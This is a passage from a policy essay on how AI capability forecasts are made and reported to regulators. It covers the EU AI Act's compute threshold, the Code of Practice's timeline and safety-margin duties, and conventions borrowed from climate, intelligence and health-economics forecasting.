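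A second recommendation is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a catastrophe if the government funds a new defence and the chance if it does not. An official cannot learn from a single forecast, such as a 20% chance of catastrophe, whether any action would reduce that chance. Conditional forecasts are also needed to fill in a regret table, where each entry depends on both the path and the policy. They are harder to check because only one of the two conditions will come true.

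Third, Sarma and colleagues recommend that several institutions routinely stress-test the influential models used to forecast AI progress, as other institutions do for climate and economic models. These institutions would be independent of the companies whose progress they assess. They would challenge the models' main assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes. The volunteer who found that the *AI 2027* simulation became infinite regardless of its starting point did this kind of work, but only after the forecast had spread widely.

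RAND discloses that three language models, OpenAI's GPT 5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, did the primary drafting of the review, which discusses the progress of all three companies. The researchers checked every reference and corrected recurring errors, including citations of papers that did not exist and claims stated more confidently than the sources allowed. They saw no systematic bias. Readers can judge the recommendations on their merits, but the review is not evidence independent of those companies' systems.

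The review also largely assumes that AI investment and progress will continue. It does not develop a scenario of long stagnation, so a government that follows its advice should add one.

### The EU's computing threshold

Some governments have written a trigger into law. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). Its developer must then meet extra duties to assess and reduce risks, unless it can show that the model does not pose systemic risk.

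The number is a parameter, but the rule rests on a structural assumption that training computation is a good guide to how dangerous a model could be. One good reason for using computation is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when no one can test the model. Hobbs and colleagues also cite an estimate that 60–95% of the improvement in language models' predictions from 2012 to 2023 came from more computation, more data and larger models.

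The link between training computation and ability is weakening for two reasons. From 2012 to 2023, the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continues for three years, a model could match one that needed 10²⁵ FLOP with only 4.4 × 10²³, far below the threshold. Models also increasingly gain ability by reasoning for longer during use, which does not count as training computation.

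Regulators have to decide what the threshold should track before they can choose a new number. Over three years, it would have to fall about 23-fold to keep covering models above a fixed level of ability, or rise 64-fold to cover only models near the frontier, where training computation has been quadrupling every year. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of more than 1,400.

The law lets the European Commission amend the threshold and add benchmarks or other indicators. Lowering the threshold addresses parameter uncertainty, while adding tests of what a model can do changes the structure of the rule. The Commission makes these changes through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states' governments can block. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its performance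 and number of users.

The Commission could decide in advance when to use these powers. One sensible warning sign would be a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP passing a dangerous-capability test that only models above that threshold had passed before. Developers' timeline estimates, which the EU's Code of Practice requires, could give earlier notice, but a review triggered by test results would work even if those estimates were wrong.

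## What forecasters should report to policymakers

AI companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to forecast their own progress. Signing is voluntary and lets them show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. The Code's chapter on the most advanced models, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of July 2025, calls for each signatory to have a framework that sorts models into tiers of systemic risk, defined mainly by what a model can do.

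Under Measure 1.1, the company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. For example, if its best model is in the second of three tiers for cyberattacks, it must estimate when it will have one in the third. The estimate can be a time range or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. The company must also justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

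The event is defined fairly precisely as the point when the company has the model, which may be months before release. But a company could write "6 to 24 months" without saying whether it gives that range a 50% or a 95% chance of being right.

The Code also doesn't call for companies to separate structural from parameter uncertainty. A company could assume exponential growth, vary only the doubling time and present the result as the full uncertainty in its forecast. For a distant tier, that could leave out most of the uncertainty, including the chance that growth accelerates or levels off.

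Signatories to the Code review their frameworks at least once a year after a model goes on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework is inadequate. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, so an estimate could be badly out of date by its next review. The Code gives a material change in a model's capabilities as an example of what would justify an early review, but does not mention a missed forecast.

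Companies must also update the safety report on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. They describe in it how they plan to develop these models over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. This amounts to a second, shorter forecast, and the AI Office, the EU body that receives these documents, could compare it with the first.

### Risk estimates and safety margins

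Under Measure 3.4, companies are to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they can choose the format. The European Commission's examples range from a one-word score, such as "moderate", to a table with a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros. A regulator can't compare one company's "moderate" with another's, or check either against what happens later.

Measure 4.1 of the Code adds a safety margin. The Code sets no minimum size, but the margin has to allow for changes in the risk, errors in assessing it and safeguards that fail. One example of what to consider is the historical accuracy of similar assessments, so a company that has often underestimated its models should use a larger margin.

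The right safety margin depends on how fast capability is growing. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, sets its example of a dangerous cyber tier at a 50% time horizon of eight hours. Suppose a company tests its models every six months, and a test could understate the horizon by a factor of two. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows 1.8-fold between tests, so the company needs a margin of 3.6 (2 × 1.8) and should treat a model as having reached the tier when its measured horizon is 2.2 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the margin is 5.7 and the company should act at 1.4 hours.

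Allowing for one jump worth two doublings would multiply the margin by another factor of four, so the company would have to act at 21 minutes. That would restrict many harmless models. A company may reasonably decide against such a large margin, but it should tell the regulator that its margin doesn't cover a jump.

### What developers have published

METR's template has a timeline form where the company fills in the probability of exceeding its current tier within a given number of months, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, its justification, its assumptions and the main sources of uncertainty. METR kept a section for these estimates when it revised the template in November 2025, but warned that it did not consider the template state of the art.

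A regulator can learn much more from three percentiles than from a range alone. The form would be even better if it had a separate row for each growth curve the company considered and a space for the probability that its models never reach the next tier.

The example tiers also show how quickly a forecast's target can go out of date. Within a year of the template's publication, Claude Mythos Preview had completed every hacking task of eight hours or more in AISI's suite. A company that had adopted that tier would probably have needed a higher one, because the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. When the company changes its tiers, it should keep its old estimates so that people can still score them.

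OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is the public summary of the company's framework under the Code. It handles some kinds of uncertainty carefully. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. But the summary has no section on when OpenAI's models will reach the next tier.

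The AI Office receives the full framework without redactions, so OpenAI may have given its estimates there. For harmful manipulation, such as large influence campaigns, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, and the summary lists no tiers. The Code asks for a timeline only where a company has defined tiers. OpenAI does list tiers for loss of control, but the second tier requires an AI broadly equivalent to a human expert on complex, sustained tasks. Observers could argue for years about whether a model had met that description, so a forecast of the date would be hard to score.

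xAI (2026) mentions trend forecasting, risk tiers and safety margins in its framework, but publishes neither the tiers nor a timeline. Meta compares a planned model with a "reference class" of similar models to anticipate its abilities and risks, which could support a forecast of what the model will do without giving a date. In another template, METR suggests forecasting how much training computation a model would need to cross a danger threshold. To turn that into a date, a company would also have to forecast how quickly its computation will grow.

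The public therefore can't compare these companies' expectations. The AI Office can, if the companies have all supplied proper estimates, but it needs staff who understand forecasting. The experts who led the chapter's drafting recommended a technical foresight unit because, they said, nobody at the Office had the job of following developments at the frontier.

The duty to forecast comes from the Code, not the AI Act itself. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks but not to give dates, so a company that shows compliance without following the Code might not have to produce a timeline. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Developers must describe their capability thresholds and safeguards, but need not estimate when their models will cross those thresholds.

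### Likelihood and confidence

Other fields have spent decades working out how to report uncertain forecasts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, reports the probability of an outcome, which it calls likelihood, separately from confidence. It rates confidence on a five-point scale, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees.

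The IPCC's Fifth Assessment of 2013 lowered the probabilities it gave its ranges to allow for possible errors in the models. In its highest-emissions scenario, the 5–95% range of model results for warming by the end of the century was 2.6 to 4.8 °C. The IPCC called that range "likely", meaning a probability of at least 66% rather than 90%, because the models could share errors or leave something out.

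On a normal curve, a 66% range extends 0.95 standard deviations either side of the mean, and a 90% range extends 1.64. If the IPCC's range had only a 66% chance of being right, a true 90% range would be about 1.7 times as wide, or 1.8 to 5.6 °C.

The same adjustment would improve some AI forecasts. A reanalysis of METR's data that assumed exponential growth gave a 95% interval of March 2028 to May 2029 for reaching a one-month time horizon. If that interval has only a 66% chance of containing the true date, the 95% interval becomes roughly September 2027 to January 2030. The wider interval includes the average dates from both of the study's accelerating curves, which the original missed. Widening a range works when the alternatives differ by degree, but a possible plateau needs a separate probability.

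American intelligence agencies follow a similar rule. Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose current version dates from 2015, bars analysts from combining a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A reader could easily take "high confidence that an attack is unlikely" to mean that there is almost no chance of an attack. Analysts must also explain the basis for their judgements and consider alternatives.

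The IPCC and the directive define many of the same words differently:

| Term | IPCC | Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About even | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

An intelligence analyst would call a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 "unlikely", while a climate scientist would call it "about as likely as not". AI forecasters should therefore give the number, whether or not they also describe it in words.

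The need for numbers became clear after 1951, when American analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the team, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. They had all agreed on the sentence, but their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Confidence is harder to put into numbers. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, suggest that analysts should say, among other things, how much their estimate might change with new information. For instance, a forecaster might give AGI by 2035 a 50% chance and expect next year's evidence to move that estimate to somewhere between 30% and 70%. If an official can wait a year before deciding, waiting could then be worthwhile. She would have much less reason to wait if the forecaster expected the estimate to stay between 48% and 52%.

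### Showing where the spread comes from

In health economics, the standard guidance is *Model Parameter Estimation and Uncertainty* (Briggs et al., 2012), written for the professional societies ISPOR and SMDM. It treats parameter and structural uncertainty as separate things to report. It recommends giving uncertain parameters probability distributions and also testing the model's structural assumptions, and warns that structural uncertainty may matter at least as much as parameter uncertainty.

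Two of their other rules would be useful for AI forecasts. The first is that an analyst who has little evidence about a parameter should give it a wide range rather than leave it out of the uncertainty analysis. The second is that moving every input up and down by an arbitrary 50% shows how sensitive a model is, but not how uncertain the inputs are. The 10% in the OECD's accelerating path is arbitrary in the same way.

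The British government's guide to analysis, the Aqua Book (2015), concentrates on who checks the work. It followed a review of government models after the transport department cancelled a 2012 competition to run a major railway line because it had miscalculated the financial guarantees required from bidders. The guide separates the official who commissions an analysis, the analyst who does it and the person who assures its quality. It also expects analysts to explain the remaining uncertainty to the commissioner.

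Departments now read AI forecasts from outside groups that never went through this process. A department that relies on such a forecast should appoint someone to check it, ideally someone with access to the forecast's code.

The Bank of England long presented its uncertainty as a fan chart, in which shaded bands spread out around a central forecast for inflation or growth. In a 2024 review of the Bank's forecasting, Ben Bernanke, former head of the US Federal Reserve, found that the charts had weak conceptual foundations, told readers little and got little public attention. He recommended dropping them and publishing alternative scenarios alongside the central forecast. He also wanted the Bank's staff to examine past forecast errors regularly.

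A fan chart shows how wide the uncertainty is but not where it comes from. With a single band for the date of AGI, readers couldn't see that the early dates assume accelerating growth and the late ones assume a slowdown. Scenarios would show these assumptions, but AI forecasters should also attach probabilities. They should report the result under each model structure, the weight given to each structure, and the combined probability.

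### A checklist

From these conventions and the ways AI forecasts have gone wrong, one can derive ten things that a forecaster should report:

1. The target, defined precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it had happened.
2. The data, and the date of the most recent result included.
3. The form of the model, and which alternatives the forecaster rejected and why.
4. The range for each important parameter, and which parameters move together.
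5. The result under each plausible structure, as well as the combined result.
6. Whether the forecast allows for jumps and changes of pace.
7. Any change the forecaster made to the model's output by judgement.
8. How accurate the forecaster's earlier forecasts were.
9. Which observations would change the forecast, and by how much.
10. Who paid for the work, and what its authors stand to gain.

The last item matters more for AI than for many other subjects. A company may want investors to expect rapid progress and regulators to expect dangerous capabilities to arrive late. These incentives don't make its forecast wrong, but a regulator should compare what the company tells each audience.

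The table applies the checklist to four publications or bodies of work:

| Item | METR's time-horizon trend | AI Futures Project's model | OECD paper | OpenAI's public summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Task length at 50% or 80% success | AI that can do all of a company's coding | Scores for nine abilities in 2030 | Risk tiers, no dates |
| Data | Results for each AI model | METR's horizons and the group's own estimates | Evidence up to October 2025 | No forecast |
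| Model form | Exponential, with other curves tested | Three stages of automation | Four rules for the doubling time | No forecast |
| Parameter ranges | Intervals | Distributions | A few alternative rates | No forecast |
| Results by structure | In separate studies | For some choices | One for each path | No forecast |
| Jumps and changes of pace | Rates for different periods | Feedback from AI research, no random jumps | Changes of pace | Cautious thresholds |
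| Judgement | Many task lengths are expert estimates | Shown next to the model's output | Calls its 10% rate relatively arbitrary | "Holistic" use of test results |
| Past accuracy | Publishes corrections | Graded *AI 2027* | None for these paths | None |
| What would change it | New tasks and scoring rules | A different growth curve | A different rate of acceleration | Conditions that would undo its safety case |
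| Interests | Relies on companies for access to some models | Known for forecasting rapid change | Shares an expert with a related review | Assesses its own products |

The AI Futures Project does well on this list because it shows how its forecasters' judgement changed the model's results, and it has compared an earlier scenario with events. METR's strength is its data, and its sensitivity studies show how far the measurements depend on its methods. The OECD paper makes the structural alternatives easy to see, but nobody can score its paths because they have no probabilities attached.

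OpenAI's summary does poorly on the checklist mostly because it isn't a forecast, and the unpublished estimates might do much better. A good result also doesn't prove that a forecast is accurate, since a forecaster can fully document a model whose inputs are guesses.

### One forecast, rewritten

Suppose that in March 2026 a consultant told a government: "AI will be able to do month-long software projects by the end of 2027." The official who reads this doesn't know how often the AI has to succeed, how sure the consultant is, or what would prove the forecast wrong. A full version, with invented weights and an invented consultant, could read:

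> There is about a 66% chance that an AI system will have a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, by the end of 2027, and about an 82% chance by the end of 2028. This measure covers self-contained tasks whose answers a computer can check, so an AI that reached 167 hours might still be unable to replace a programmer. The forecast uses METR's results up to March 2026, starting from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% interval: 5 to 66 hours), and includes three paths.

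| Path | Weight | Chance by end of 2027 | Chance by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The horizon doubles about every 4 months | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| Doublings slow to the average pace since 2019, about 6.5 months | 25% | 35% | 90% |
| Progress stalls before the horizon reaches a month | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Combined | 100% | 66% | 82% |

> The consultant chose the weights by judgement. Equal weights would give 43% and 63%. On the first path, the 80% range for the date is November 2026 to November 2027. The forecast leaves out accelerating curves because they change the date for this target by only a few months. It also leaves out jumps, though a jump worth two doublings would bring the first path's date forward by eight months. Six of the consultant's last ten 80% ranges contained the outcome, so these ranges may be too narrow. By September 2026 the horizon should be about 40 hours on the first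 path and 25 on the second. The consultant's employer sells AI software to the government.

The 66% is the weighted sum 0.6 × 95% + 0.25 × 35% + 0.15 × 0%. An official who thinks a stall is more likely can change the weights and recalculate the sum in a minute.

The September figures also allow an early check. By autumn 2026, the best models could reportedly do tasks of about 40 hours, as on the first, faster path. But if the new measurement is as noisy as the one for Opus 4.6, a reading of 40 hours is only about 1.3 times as probable on the first path as on the second. The first path's weight would therefore rise from 2.4 to about 3.1 times that of the second. Without this calculation, an official might have taken the match as proof of the first path.

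### What readers do with uncertainty

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces readers' trust, as forecasters sometimes worry it will. The five experiments involved 5,780 people in total, included one on the BBC News website, and used figures such as unemployment and migration. People who saw a numerical range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and its source only slightly less. A vague verbal warning that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

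Ranges and probabilities can also improve decisions. In an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), participants had to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a predicted temperature. This result may not carry over to AI timelines, because a road manager learns the next morning whether the road froze, while a minister who reads a forecast for 2035 has to wait years to see whether it was right.

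The evidence on reporting structural uncertainty is less reassuring. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that in earlier experiments, error ranges usually had neutral or positive effects on readers, but reports of disagreement among experts often had negative ones. A table with a different answer for each growth curve could look like expert disagreement, even if one forecaster produced all of it. Forecasters should probably accept this risk, because hiding the differences would leave officials unprepared for the other curves. They can reduce the risk by explaining why the curves differ and giving a combined probability.

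Likelihood terms also lose information when they appear without numbers. Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested the IPCC's terms in 24 countries and found that readers took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Readers' estimates were closer to the intended probabilities when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the term.

Readers may more often ignore the uncertainty altogether, as users of the 1980 oil forecasts did. Charles Manski, an economist who studies false certainty in policy analysis, recounts that when an adviser offered President Lyndon Johnson a range for a forecast, Johnson reportedly rejected it and told him to give a single number.

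A reader who does notice a range can pick whichever end suits her. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann et al., 2017) found that people's prior views influenced which values in a range they considered most likely. Telling them how the probability was distributed across the range reduced the effect. This is another reason to give percentiles, or the probability of an event by a given year, instead of only a range such as "2027 to 2040".

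A full statement takes longer to write and read, and a minister may read only the first line, so that line should contain the probability, the date and the most important assumption. For the month-long software projects, it could be: "About a two-in-three chance by the end of 2027, but only one in three if progress slows to its average pace since 2019." The minister's advisers can read the rest, and the forecaster should file the full statement so that someone can score the forecast in 2028.
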